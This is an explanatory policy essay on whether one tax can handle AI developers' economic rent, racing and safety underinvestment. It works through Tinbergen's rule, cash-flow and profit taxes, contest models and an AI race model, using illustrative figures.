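# Separate policy instruments for AI profits, racing and safety

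## What are the three problems, and why might each need its own policy instrument?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This takes a very large amount of computing power, and the few companies that can afford it compete closely for customers, staff and investment. Governments have begun to consider special taxes on these companies for different reasons. Some legislators want the public to share in the profits. Others worry that competition pushes developers to release systems before anyone understands the dangers, or that developers spend too little on safety.

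These concerns correspond to three separate economic problems: economic rent, a racing externality, and safety underinvestment. In the early 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out the standard rule for how many policies a government needs to address several problems at once. To hit several independent targets exactly, it needs at least as many independent instruments. A target is a result that policy aims at, such as an amount of revenue or a lower level of risk. An instrument is something a government can set directly, such as a tax rate, a subsidy, a cap or a testing requirement.

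A single tax would be convenient. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that firms already know how to file and pay taxes and governments already know how to audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster. A legislator with one realistic chance to pass an AI law therefore has good reason to use one tax for every aim.

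### Economic rent

Economic rent is profit above the level needed to make an investment worthwhile. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion training a model, and the model earns $14 billion after running costs over the next year. The accounting profit is $4 billion. Because the venture is risky, investors require a return of 15 per cent, or $1.5 billion, to choose it over other investments. The remaining $2.5 billion is rent, because the developer would have trained the model without it.

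Finance ministries like rent as a source of revenue because a tax that falls only on rent need not discourage investment (economists call such a tax neutral). A 40 per cent tax on the $2.5 billion of rent takes $1 billion and leaves the investors $3 billion, twice what they required. An ordinary profit tax can discourage investment. If the model had brought in only $12 billion, the accounting profit would have been $2 billion and the rent $0.5 billion. A 40 per cent tax on the accounting profit would have left the investors $1.2 billion, less than they required, so they would not have funded the model. A 40 per cent tax on the rent would have left them $1.8 billion.

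Rent can last wherever competitors cannot quickly copy what makes a business profitable. In frontier AI, the likely sources are access to scarce chips, staff who know unpublished methods, and a large base of existing users. Governments also have a longer-term reason to want revenue from taxing AI. Faivre and Cen describe a growing body of public finance research on how governments will raise money if AI moves economic value from labour towards capital and wages supply less of the tax base. They suggest that governments could spend the proceeds of AI taxes on education, programmes for displaced workers, infrastructure or AI oversight.

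Neither high revenue nor one very profitable year proves that a company earns rent. Suppose ten developers each spend $10 billion and only one succeeds, earning $115 billion. The winner reports a $105 billion profit. But investors put $100 billion into the ten ventures and got back $115 billion, exactly the 15 per cent return they required, so the ventures together earned no rent. If investors had expected a heavy tax on the winner and no relief for the nine losers, they would not have invested.

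### The racing externality

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who take no part in an activity, which the person responsible for the activity does not count. For example, Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio, an electricity utility, told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of growing demand from data centres. Households were therefore helping to pay for the growth of other people's businesses. A tariff from Ohio's Public Utilities Commission requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they contract for, even when they use less, for up to 12 years.

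The racing externality is the cost that a developer imposes on rivals and the public by rushing. Faivre and Cen include "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the costs that AI companies can shift onto others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can release a model two months early by skipping some safety tests. Early release is worth $300 million to the company, of which $50 million comes from customers who are glad to have the product sooner and $250 million from business taken from rivals. Skipping the tests also raises the chance of a $100 billion accident by half a percentage point, an expected loss of $500 million. The developer would bear only a tenth of that loss, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, because a $100 billion claim would bankrupt it long before it had paid in full. It therefore expects to come out $250 million ahead and skips the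 tests. For society as a whole, the rivals' $250 million loss cancels the developer's gain from them, leaving a $50 million benefit against an expected loss of $500 million.

If the three rivals respond by skipping their tests too, customers return to their original developers and nobody keeps the $250 million, but the additional risk of an accident is roughly four times as large. Any one developer that went back to full testing would lose customers to the others. All four might prefer that everyone test, but none of them can bring that about alone.

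A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the British economist Arthur Pigou, makes a firm pay for harm it causes others. In the example, the public bears $450 million of expected loss that the developer does not count. A $450 million charge for skipping the tests would turn the developer's $250 million gain into a $200 million loss, so the developer would run the tests and owe nothing. A corrective tax that works this well raises no revenue, so a government could not also use it to fund schools.

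In practice, haste is hard to tax because nobody measures it directly. Utilities already meter electricity and water, so a tax on either has a ready base. To tax haste, a government has to pick something measurable that rises and falls with it, and how well the tax works will depend on how closely the two move together.

### Safety underinvestment

Safety underinvestment means that developers spend less than would be best for society on testing, on protecting their models from theft, and on research into making AI systems behave as people intend. It has two causes. Some of the harm that safety work prevents would have fallen on other people, so the developer has little reason to pay to prevent it. Rivals can also copy safety knowledge, so the developer that pays for a discovery receives only part of its value.

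A method for detecting dangerous faults might cost $100 million to develop. It would save the developer $40 million in losses and save the public $40 million in harm from that developer's systems. Three rivals could copy the method at almost no cost, and each copy would prevent another $40 million of harm. The total benefit would be $200 million, twice the cost, but the developer counts only its own $40 million and so drops the project.

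Stricter liability would deal with one of the causes. If courts made the developer pay for all the harm its systems do, the developer would value the method at $80 million. That is still less than $100 million, because the benefit from rivals' copies goes to other people. A subsidy of a little over $20 million would close the gap, but without stricter liability the subsidy would have to exceed $60 million. Letting the developer charge rivals for the method is another possibility, but some rivals would decline to pay and keep using less safe systems.

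Safety underinvestment and the racing externality overlap, because in both cases a developer ignores harm to others. But racing concerns when a developer trains and releases a system, while underinvestment concerns how much it spends on safety work. A developer can spend heavily on safety and still release too early, because some faults appear only after months of trial use, regardless of budget.

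### Each problem without the others

A company might hold exclusive rights to a valuable set of medical scans and sell a diagnostic model trained on them. It earns rent, but it has no rival to race and a medical regulator checks that its testing is thorough, so the other two problems don't arise. A government could reasonably tax the rent and would have no need to slow the company down.

Developers can race even when there is no rent. Suppose several developers chase the same market and bid so much for chips and researchers that their eventual revenue only just covers their spending. Even if a regulator holds each developer's safety spending at the right level, they may still release systems faster than hospitals, banks and governments can prepare for them. A tax on rent would raise nothing in this market, however dangerous the race became. There is reason to expect cases like this, since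 developers trying to beat one another spend money that would otherwise have been profit.

The remaining case is a government laboratory with no competitors and no profits. It has no reason to hurry, but it can still spend too little on safety if the people who would suffer from an accident have no influence over its budget.

Real developers may well have all three problems at once, to varying degrees. A policy that suits a rich company with a secure lead can be useless when many unprofitable companies are racing each other.

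### Tinbergen's rule

Tinbergen trained as a physicist. In 1945 he became the first director of the Netherlands' Central Planning Bureau, which forecast the economy for the Dutch government, and in 1969 he shared the first Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. His work on policy grew out of the numerical models of whole economies he built in the 1930s. These models used equations to link policies, such as tax rates and public spending, to results, such as employment and prices.

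To make a forecast, an economist puts policies into a model and solves for the results. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952), Tinbergen observed that a government making policy has the reverse problem. It has already chosen the results it wants and must solve for the policy settings.

The rule follows from counting equations. Let the model have N equations. They contain K results that the government cares about, J results that it does not, and L policies. A forecaster has K + J unknowns, and can normally solve the model if K + J = N. The government has chosen the K results and wants to find the L policies. The J other results remain unknown, so it needs L + J = N. Both conditions hold only if K = L, that is, if there are as many instruments as targets. With too few instruments, the equations outnumber the unknowns and the targets are, in general, inconsistent with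 one another. With more instruments than targets, many different settings would work and the government needs some further reason to choose among them. (The abstract of the 1952 article, as printed, pairs these two outcomes the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

Tinbergen (1998), in *Problems of planning economic policy*, an essay dating from 1959, conceded that the true aim of policy is to maximize social welfare, but thought economists knew too little to do so directly. In practice, they choose numerical targets, such as full employment and a stable price level, and assume that meeting them gives the best outcome. He also warned that the targets may contradict one another. Both points apply to AI, where even less is known and there is no agreed unit for measuring racing, as there is for unemployment.

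For two targets and two taxes, the reasoning needs only a little algebra. Let R be the revenue that a government raises and S the amount by which it cuts racing, each measured as a change from what would have happened without the policy. Let A and B be the rates of two taxes, in points. Then

R = a₁A + b₁B

S = a₂A + b₂B

Here a₁ is the revenue from one point of tax A, and a₂ is the cut in racing from one point of tax A. The numbers b₁ and b₂ are the corresponding effects of tax B. The equations are linear, which means that the tenth point of a tax has the same effect as the first. This is a fair approximation for small changes and a poor one for large changes. Solving for the two rates gives

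A = (b₂R − b₁S) / Δ

B = (a₁S − a₂R) / Δ

where Δ = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. For any values of R and S that the government chooses, there is exactly one pair of rates that delivers them, unless Δ is zero.

Δ is zero when the two taxes raise revenue and reduce racing in the same ratio. The government could then raise one tax and lower the other to match without changing either revenue or racing. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) state the general condition in *The theory of economic policy*. Having at least as many instruments as targets is necessary, but it is sufficient only if the instruments are also linearly independent, because instruments "may be sufficient in number but unable to generate separate effects". With three targets, the government therefore needs three instruments, none of which has effects that a mix of the other two could reproduce.

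### Two taxes and two goals

In an illustrative example, a government wants 30 units of revenue and a 20-unit cut in racing. Each point of tax A raises 1 unit of revenue and does not reduce racing, as a well-designed tax on economic rent might. Each point of tax B raises 0.5 units of revenue and reduces racing by 1 unit, as a tax on hasty development might.

Only tax B affects racing, so the government needs to set it at 20 points. That raises 10 units of revenue. The other 20 units have to come from tax A, which also needs to be set at 20 points. The table compares this result with the alternatives.

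| Policy | Revenue (goal: 30) | Cut in racing (goal: 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points of A and 20 points of B | 30 | 20 |
| 20 points of B only | 10 | 20 |
| 60 points of B only | 30 | 60 |
| 30 points of A only | 30 | 0 |
| 15 points of A and 15 points of tax C, which has the same effects as A | 30 | 0 |

Tax B alone always misses one of the goals. At 20 points it raises too little money, and at 60 points it cuts racing three times as much as the government intended. Adding tax C to tax A gives the government the required two taxes but no influence on racing, even if tax C has a different name, legal basis and collecting department. A levy on AI companies' shares and a tax on their rent could have the same problem if both raised money and neither changed how fast anyone worked.

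A tax can affect both goals and still add nothing to what another tax does. One point of tax D raises 1 unit of revenue and cuts racing by 2 units, the same as two points of tax B. Under any combination of B and D, revenue is half the cut in racing, so a cut of 20 units always comes with 10 units of revenue.

Conversely, two taxes on the same business can be independent, depending on how companies respond to each. Faivre and Cen compare a tax on a data centre's electricity use with a tax on the capacity it reserves from the grid. The first encourages the company to use less electricity, and the second encourages it to keep its demand steady and predictable.

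Instruments can be independent even if each affects more than one target. Suppose each point of tax A worsens racing by 0.1 units because developers hurry to earn back what they have paid. The government can still hit both targets, with about 19 points of A and 22 points of B, but it has to work out the two rates together, which is harder when different agencies set them.

A third goal works in the same way. Suppose the government also wants developers to spend 10 units more on safety, and each point of a subsidy raises safety spending by 2 units and costs 1 unit of revenue. A subsidy of 5 points meets the goal and costs 5 units, so tax A has to rise from 20 points to 25 to keep revenue at 30 after paying for the subsidy. Tax B stays at 20.

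### Where the rule can mislead

Nearly identical instruments are a more common problem than identical ones. Suppose tax E replaces tax A, and each point of tax E raises 0.55 units of revenue and produces a cut of 1 unit. Tax E raises only 0.05 units more revenue per point than tax B, so meeting both targets would take 400 points of tax E and a 380-point subsidy on whatever tax B falls on. This plan would be impractical and also fragile. If tax E actually raised 0.54 units per point, revenue would be 26 units instead of 30. In the original plan, the same error of 0.01 in tax A's yield would reduce revenue by 0.2 units.

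The American macroeconomist James Tobin (1982) thought that governments of his day had many fiscal and monetary instruments, but that these had nearly the same relative effects on unemployment and inflation. He called them "virtually collinear" and did not think that changing the mix would help. He also reported his colleague Alan Blinder's suspicion that policymakers who receive a new tool will soon find a new goal as well. AI taxes look vulnerable to this. A government might introduce a levy to pay for oversight and then face demands that the levy also slow the race and compensate displaced workers.

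A government with fewer instruments than targets can still try to miss its targets by as little as possible. Acocella and colleagues credit this approach to Henri Theil, who followed Tinbergen in Rotterdam. The government gives each kind of miss a weight and chooses the setting with the smallest weighted total. If it has only tax B, squares each miss and weights the two goals equally, the best rate is 28 points. Revenue is then 14 units, which is 16 short of the target, and racing falls by 28 units, which is 8 more than intended. A government that cared mainly about revenue would choose a higher rate, which would bring revenue closer to its target but reduce racing even further than intended.

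All of these calculations treat the effects of a tax as fixed. The American economist Robert Lucas criticised that assumption in 1976, arguing that people change their behaviour when they expect a policy. For example, a developer that expects a tax on hasty development to start next year may rush to finish its training runs this year, so the tax would speed up the race before slowing it. Acocella and colleagues accept this as a strong objection to the original theory but do not think it leaves governments powerless. Companies will react in line with their own aims, but they generally cannot offset a policy completely and often do not want to. A government can include the expected reactions when it estimates the effects of each tax, though hardly any such estimates exist yet for frontier AI.

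Two independent taxes can also fail because of limits on their rates. If the revenue goal were 5 units instead of 30, the 20 points of tax B would raise too much money. Tax A would then have to be set at minus 5 points, which is a payment to the companies that a legislature may well refuse to make.

The rule is about hitting targets exactly, whatever values the government chooses. Some combinations of targets need fewer instruments. If the goals happened to be 10 units of revenue and a 20-unit cut in racing, tax B alone would hit both at 20 points. More often, a government wants at least a certain amount. If it wants at least 30 units of revenue and at least a 20-unit cut in racing, 60 points of tax B would meet both goals without tax A. No rate of tax A alone would meet both, because tax A has no effect on racing. Whether 60 points of tax B is good policy depends on the extra 40 units of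 slowing, which might be a welcome margin of safety, or might delay useful medical research and let developers in countries without the tax take the lead.

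## Can a single tax on profits do all three jobs?

A tax on profits can raise a lot of money from a rich industry, and economists know how to design one that does not discourage investment. But a tax designed this way does not change companies' decisions, so it cannot slow a race or make anyone more careful. Cruder profit taxes do change decisions, but some would slow a race and others would speed it up, depending on which costs companies can deduct and what they hope to gain by winning.

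### Why a cash-flow tax leaves choices unchanged

The American economist E. Cary Brown explained the principle in 1948. Under a cash-flow tax, the government takes a fixed share of all the money a company receives and pays the same share of all the money it spends. The developer in the earlier example spends $10 billion training a model and earns $14 billion a year later, and its investors require a return of 15 per cent. If the tax rate is 40 per cent, the government pays $4 billion of the cost at once and later takes $5.6 billion of the earnings. The investors put in $6 billion and get back $8.4 billion, a return of 40 per cent, which is the same as they would have earned without the tax.

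The government also does well, receiving $5.6 billion for its $4 billion when private investors would have required $4.6 billion. The extra $1 billion is 40 per cent of the venture's $2.5 billion of rent, although nobody had to calculate the rent or know the investors' required return. If the model had earned only $11.5 billion, there would have been no rent, but the investors would still have gone ahead because they would have received $6.9 billion for their $6 billion, exactly the 15 per cent return they required.

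The general argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose a choice brings a company receipts of G and costs of C, both valued at the same date. Without the tax, the company keeps G − C. With a cash-flow tax at rate t, it keeps

(1 − t)G − (1 − t)C = (1 − t)(G − C)

A tax at any rate t below 100 per cent shrinks the rewards of every option in the same proportion, so whichever choice makes G − C largest also makes (1 − t)(G − C) largest. In *Government as Investor*, Morrow (2017) compares the government to an investment partner, which contributes capital and shares in losses as well as gains.

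The result depends on companies deducting their spending immediately. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank in Washington, gives a simple version of the algebra. Let t be the tax rate and f the share of a dollar of spending that a company can deduct immediately. The dollar costs the company 1 − ft today, and if the investment returns r, the company later keeps (1 − t)(1 + r). When f is 1, the tax rate cancels out. When f is less than 1, the investment has to earn more to be worthwhile.

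The effect can be large. Suppose investors require a 15 per cent return after tax and the tax rate is 40 per cent. A company that deducts its spending at once will accept any one-year project that returns at least 15 per cent before tax. If it has to wait a year for the deduction, the project needs to return 25 per cent. A model that costs $10 billion and earns $12 billion would go ahead only if the company could deduct the cost at once.

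The closer a tax comes to taking only rent, the less it changes a developer's decisions about investment, haste and safety. This neutrality is a problem for a government that wants one tax to do three jobs. The developer that could skip its safety tests expected to gain $250 million by doing so. A 40 per cent cash-flow tax reduces the gain to $150 million and a 90 per cent tax reduces it to $25 million, but the developer skips the tests in every case. The method for detecting dangerous faults would have left its developer $60 million worse off. A 40 per cent tax reduces the loss to $36 million, but the developer still drops the project.

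### How heavily governments could tax AI rents

If a tax discourages nothing, its rate can in principle be very high. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider how governments could raise money if machines did almost all economically valuable work. They argue that governments should avoid taxing the normal return on capital, the return investors need in order to invest. Where governments can isolate the rent above that return, Korinek and Lockwood think it could be taxed at close to 100 per cent.

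Korinek and Lockwood expect AI rents to come partly from market concentration, which lets a few companies earn more than they would in a competitive market. Other rents come from fixed factors, which are assets that nobody can produce more of, such as land. The AI economy might add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets. The chapter's formal model covers only fixed factors, and Korinek and Lockwood extend the conclusion to monopoly profits by verbal argument. The Brookings Institution, which published the chapter as a working paper, notes that Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic and that the company had no input into the analysis.

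Rent is hard to recognise. For example, the profit of the one successful developer among ten was a quasi-rent, a reward for a risky investment already made. If the government cannot separate rent from the normal return at all, it has to tax both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best common rate is higher when rent is a larger share of income and when its ownership is more unequal. The tax still does some damage, because part of it falls on returns that investors needed.

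The chapter argues for high rates as a way to raise revenue. It states that it does not analyse taxes as a way to steer behaviour, and it leaves the social harms and existential risks of AI to other work. It therefore gives good reasons to think a rent tax could pay for public services, but no reason to think the tax would make AI development slower or safer.

The rent may also go to companies other than the developers. According to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, some chip companies have already earned substantial revenue from the AI boom, while companies that make models still face fundamental questions about how to make a profit. A tax on developers' rent could raise very little for years while the developers race one another. Korinek and Lockwood say the case for taxing rent also applies to producers of computing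 hardware that earn monopoly profits.

### Why ordinary profit taxes are not neutral

Few existing profit taxes work as Brown described, because governments rarely send cheques to companies that lose money. More often, a company carries its loss forward and deducts it from profits in later years. A large company with other profitable businesses can deduct the cost of training a model immediately, so the tax is close to neutral for it. Google, for example, can set Google DeepMind's costs against its advertising profits. A start-up with no other income has to wait, and may close before it can use the deduction, so the same tax discourages it from investing.

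*Cashflow Tax for Australia* (2025), from the Centre for Independent Studies, a free-market think tank in Sydney, contains several objections to the idea. One is that no government can credibly promise full refunds, and another is that a government will be tempted to break its promises once companies have spent their money. Suppose the tax rate is 20 per cent when the developer spends its $10 billion and 50 per cent when the $14 billion comes in. The investors put in $8 billion and receive $7 billion, so they lose money on a successful model. Investors who fear this will behave as though the tax were heavier than it is.

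The think tank also objects that the state would need to know each firm's cost of capital, which is impossible. This does not apply to Brown's design, which calculates the tax without that figure. It does apply if, instead of paying refunds, the government lets companies carry losses forward with interest, because officials then have to choose an interest rate. The Centre for Independent Studies also argues that the tax would treat the rewards of innovation as free surpluses. That is a fair criticism of a tax without refunds, but with full refunds the government would share the cost of the failures that those rewards have to cover.

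Existing taxes also treat some kinds of investment better than others. In *Tax Neutrality and Intangible Capital*, Fullerton and Lyon examined the American tax reform of 1986, which abolished a tax credit for equipment in order to treat investments more equally. Companies could still deduct research and advertising immediately, so these kept an advantage over machinery and buildings. American law has changed several times since then, but the general point applies to frontier AI developers, who spend heavily on both researchers and computers. If a 40 per cent tax lets a company deduct salaries immediately and chips a year later, a project that spends only on research needs a return of 15 per cent, while one that spends only on chips needs 25 per cent.

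Korinek and Lockwood point out that a profit tax can also distort investment in the other direction, by subsidising it. Some tax systems let companies deduct the cost of an asset faster than it wears out and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, which can make the effective tax rate on the investment negative. For example, if a company pays 40 per cent tax, deducts the whole cost of a data centre at once and borrows at 8 per cent, it breaks even if the data centre returns only 4.8 per cent. Under these rules, a higher tax rate makes the subsidy larger.

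These departures from neutrality are well established in theory, so real corporate taxes can change both how much innovation happens and what kind. Faivre and Cen list slower innovation and weaker national competitiveness among the main risks of taxing AI. The size of the effect on frontier developers is much harder to estimate, because their spending has grown very quickly and depends heavily on expectations about a market that does not yet exist.

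### A contest between two developers

A contest model, in which rivals spend money to raise their chance of winning a prize, gives a rough idea of how different profit taxes affect a race. The numbers below are an original illustration, not taken from a published study. Two developers compete for a market worth 100. The winner gets the whole market, and both developers bear the cost of their own spending. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so a developer that spends x against a rival that spends y wins with probability x/(x + y).

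Let V be the value of the prize to the winner after tax, and c the after-tax cost of one unit of spending. The developer expects to gain

V × x/(x + y) − c × x

An extra unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². It keeps spending until the extra chance is worth no more than the extra cost, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = c. The two developers are identical, so they spend the same amount. Replacing y with x gives V/(4x) = c, or

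x = V/(4c)

Each developer spends a quarter of V/c, where V is the after-tax prize and c is the after-tax cost of a unit of spending. Without a tax, V is 100 and c is 1, so each spends 25.

A 50 per cent cash-flow tax halves both the prize, to 50, and the cost of a unit of spending, to 0.5, so each developer still spends 25. If the government instead taxes the winner's receipts at 50 per cent and allows no deductions, the prize falls to 50 but a unit still costs 1, so each spends 12.5. A third design, closer to many existing taxes, lets the winner deduct its spending but gives the loser no refund. The cost of spending then depends on who wins, and each developer spends 20.

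| Tax at 50 per cent | Total spending on the race | Revenue | Developers' combined profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Cash-flow tax | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Profit tax with no refund for the loser | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Tax on receipts with no deductions | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The tax with no deductions comes as close as a single tax can to both raising revenue and slowing the race. It raises twice as much money as the cash-flow tax, halves spending on the race and leaves the developers just as well off, because the government collects money they would otherwise have spent trying to beat each other.

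With this tax alone, the government cannot set revenue and race spending separately, for the reason Tinbergen gave. To halve the race it must collect 50, and if it wants to collect only 30 it can cut spending by only 15. The tax also raises the cost of safety work along with everything else. And it does serious damage where there is no race. A company with no rival might need to spend 80 on a medical product that will earn 100. A tax of half its receipts would leave it with a loss of 30, so it would cancel the product. A 50% cash-flow tax would leave it with a profit of 10.

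The prize is also fixed in the model, so everything the developers spend is wasted from society's point of view. In reality, some of the money pays for better products. A tax that halves spending might therefore delay benefits as well as dangers, and a government cannot use the model to weigh one against the other.

### When winning is worth more than money

The cash-flow tax is neutral in the contest only if the developers care solely about taxable profit. Some may also want prestige or influence over how the world uses AI, or want to keep the technology from a rival they distrust. Governments add to the pressure to race. CNAS warns that America's interest in staying ahead of its competitors could override concerns about misuse and control.

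Suppose the winning developer also gets something worth 20 that the government cannot tax. Without any tax, the prize is worth 120 and each developer spends 30, for a total of 60. With a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, the winner keeps 50 of the money and all of the untaxed 20, so V is 70. Each unit of spending costs a developer 0.5 after tax, so each spends 35 and the total rises to 70. The government collects 15, which is half of the 30 in taxable money left after spending.

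The tax has sped up the race because the government pays half the cost of competing but receives less than half of the prize. Higher rates make this worse. At 80 per cent, the developers spend 100, as much as the whole market is worth, and revenue is zero. Above that rate, the government pays out more than it takes in. Revenue peaks at only slightly more than 15, at a rate of about 55 per cent.

This weakens the argument for taxing rent at close to 100 per cent, at least in markets where companies race for more than money. At such a rate, owners have almost no financial stake left, so untaxed rewards determine what they do. A tax with no deductions would not have this problem. With the same untaxed prize, it would cut total spending from 60 to 35 and raise 50 in revenue.

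The untaxed value is hard to estimate, and it probably differs between a listed company whose shareholders want profits and a company whose founders believe they must reach advanced AI before someone worse does. Even a modest value matters when the tax rate is high, because in this model it increases total spending by half the untaxed value divided by the share of profit that companies keep.

### Sharing the winnings

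The best argument for using a profit tax to slow racing is that it would make winning matter less, so developers would take fewer risks to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this idea in a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

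In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose there are n teams and all have chosen safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than letting a rival win by s × e, so the cut is worth εse/μ to the team. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

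s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Lower enmity means higher safety. Having more teams makes matters worse, and so does a technology in which skipping precautions counts for more than skill, which is what a low μ represents.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give the following risks.

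| What the teams know | Risk when enmity is 1 | Risk when enmity is 0.75 | Risk when enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 56% | 42% |

Reducing enmity cuts the risk in every case, but by very different amounts. The risk falls to zero only when the teams know nothing about their capabilities, and developers that publish test results for their models know a good deal. These results come from a deliberately simple model, which was offered as a source of insight and was not tested against any real race.

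The remedies they propose are trust between nations and groups, shared technology, joint projects and common aims. They do not mention taxes, but the argument extends to money. In the contest between two developers, suppose the winner has to give the loser 25 out of its 100. The winner then has 75 and the loser 25, so the developers compete for the difference of 50. Each developer spends 12.5 instead of 25, so the race is half as intense. Each also expects to make 37.5, up from 25, because it wastes less money trying to win.

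Developers might therefore agree to share profits without a tax. Korinek and Lockwood discuss windfall clauses, which are voluntary commitments by companies to share exceptional returns. But an agreement between rivals to share profits with each other resembles a cartel, and a competition authority could well forbid it.

Whether a tax calms the race in this way depends on who gets the money. If developers care only about profit, a rival's success is worth nothing to them, the same as a disaster, so enmity is 1. A 50 per cent tax halves the value of their own success but leaves the other two values at zero, so enmity is still 1. The developers have less to gain from winning, but they also have less to lose from a disaster that ends their chance of winning.

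Enmity falls if the government passes some of the tax revenue to the losers. If the winner of a 100 prize pays 50 in tax and the government gives 25 of that to the loser, a rival's success is worth half as much to a developer as its own, and enmity is 0.5. But the government has given up half of its revenue. Public spending on schools or hospitals does very little to console a defeated developer, whose owners and staff benefit only as ordinary citizens. Each dollar of tax can therefore either fund public services or reduce the stakes of the race, but not both.

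### Whether a profit tax makes developers more careful

A tax on profits can make a developer more careful if an accident would cause it a loss that it cannot deduct. The tax reduces the reward for taking a risk but not the loss from an accident.

For example, the developer that skips its safety tests earns $300 million by releasing early and expects to bear $50 million of the accident losses. If it can deduct those losses, a profit tax reduces both figures by the same proportion and doesn't change its decision. If it cannot, a 40 per cent tax cuts the reward to $180 million but leaves the expected loss at $50 million, so the developer still skips the tests. The tax would have to exceed 83 per cent before the loss outweighed the reward.

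The result is different if courts and regulators already make developers pay for much of the harm. Suppose the developer expected to bear $250 million, half of the total expected loss. Without a tax, it would still gain $50 million by skipping the tests. A 20 per cent tax would reduce the reward for skipping them to $240 million, which is less than the loss it expected to bear, so it would run the tests. A profit tax can therefore strengthen a penalty that is nearly large enough to make developers run the tests, but it does little when the penalty is small.

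The same effect can increase spending on safety. The method for detecting faults costs $100 million and saves the developer $40 million in losses. If the developer can deduct the cost but could not have deducted the losses, a tax of more than 60 per cent brings its cost below $40 million, so it buys the method. The government then pays for most of the method through the deduction. It also pays the same share of anything else the developer buys, including the chips and staff it needs to go faster.

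Whether a profit tax makes a company more careful depends largely on which losses the company would bear and could not deduct. Many countries, including the United States, generally do not let companies deduct fines, but damages paid to victims are often deductible as an ordinary business expense. After a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer, the owners would mainly lose the company's future profits. The tax has already reduced the value of those profits by the same proportion as the reward for taking the risk, so it does not make the developer any more careful about such a disaster.

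Personal losses may be more important. Executives and researchers could lose their reputations, their freedom or, in the worst accidents, their lives, and no tax code shares those losses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −100. Enmity is 0.5, because the value of a rival's success is halfway between the other two. A 50 per cent tax cuts the value of the team's own success to 50 but leaves the value of a disaster at −100, so enmity falls to about 0.33. For two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with μ at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

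A profit tax can reduce the danger from developers who fear that a disaster would hurt them. It has no such effect on developers who think a disaster is impossible or expect it to hurt others instead. The developers who most need to slow down are more likely to be in the second group.

### Windfall taxes and the risks of large models

Faivre and Cen make a more limited case for using profit taxes against these dangers. They note that some of the greatest risks come from large models with both beneficial and harmful uses, and that nobody can prevent every harmful use. Many of the harms are also too widespread for courts to trace to a particular product. A tax on windfall or excess profits, meaning profits above some ordinary level, would at least fall on the large companies that gain most from developing these models.

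They also see a practical advantage in taxing profits. A tax on models above a certain size needs a definition of size, such as the computing power used in training, and companies can restructure to stay just below the threshold. Tax authorities are used to measuring profits, but AI profits are harder to isolate when AI is one part of a larger business. Faivre and Cen suggest that companies could report their AI profits separately or put their AI activities into a dedicated subsidiary. Either method would give a company such as Google a reason to report AI profits as advertising profits.

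The main limitation of a windfall tax, as Faivre and Cen concede, is that it does not distinguish between good and bad uses of a model or put a price on any particular harm. If one developer tests thoroughly and earns large profits while another releases a dangerous model and loses money, only the careful developer pays the tax, and neither would save any tax by behaving more safely. Faivre and Cen say elsewhere that a corrective tax should fall on something the taxpayer can reduce, and that the case for correction is stronger the closer the tax is to the harmful activity, a test that a windfall tax fails.

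A tax on profits can raise money to deal with the risks. Faivre and Cen report that the American budget for 2026 included up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. A windfall tax that raised $1 billion would cover that a hundred times over. Congress would decide whether the money reached the Center, since tax revenue goes into the general budget unless a law reserves it for a purpose.

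A windfall tax can also raise or lower spending on the race, depending on how the law defines a windfall. In the contest between two developers, suppose the government takes 50 per cent of any profit above 50 and gives the loser no refund. Each developer now spends 30, so total spending rises from 50 to 60, and the tax raises only 10. Winning is still very attractive because the first 50 of profit is untaxed. Above that threshold, each extra unit the winner has spent on the race cuts its tax by half a unit. If the threshold is instead a 10 per cent return on what the company has spent, total spending falls to about 43 and the tax raises about 38.

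## What would slow a dangerous race?

A tax on profits changes how much the winner of a race keeps, and affects how fast developers work only as a side effect. To control the pace more directly, a government has to act on something that determines it. The main candidates are the computing power used for training ("compute"), the timing of releases, and the number of rivals close to the lead.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed". Pacing in this sense concerns when a system first exists, which may be months before anyone can buy it.

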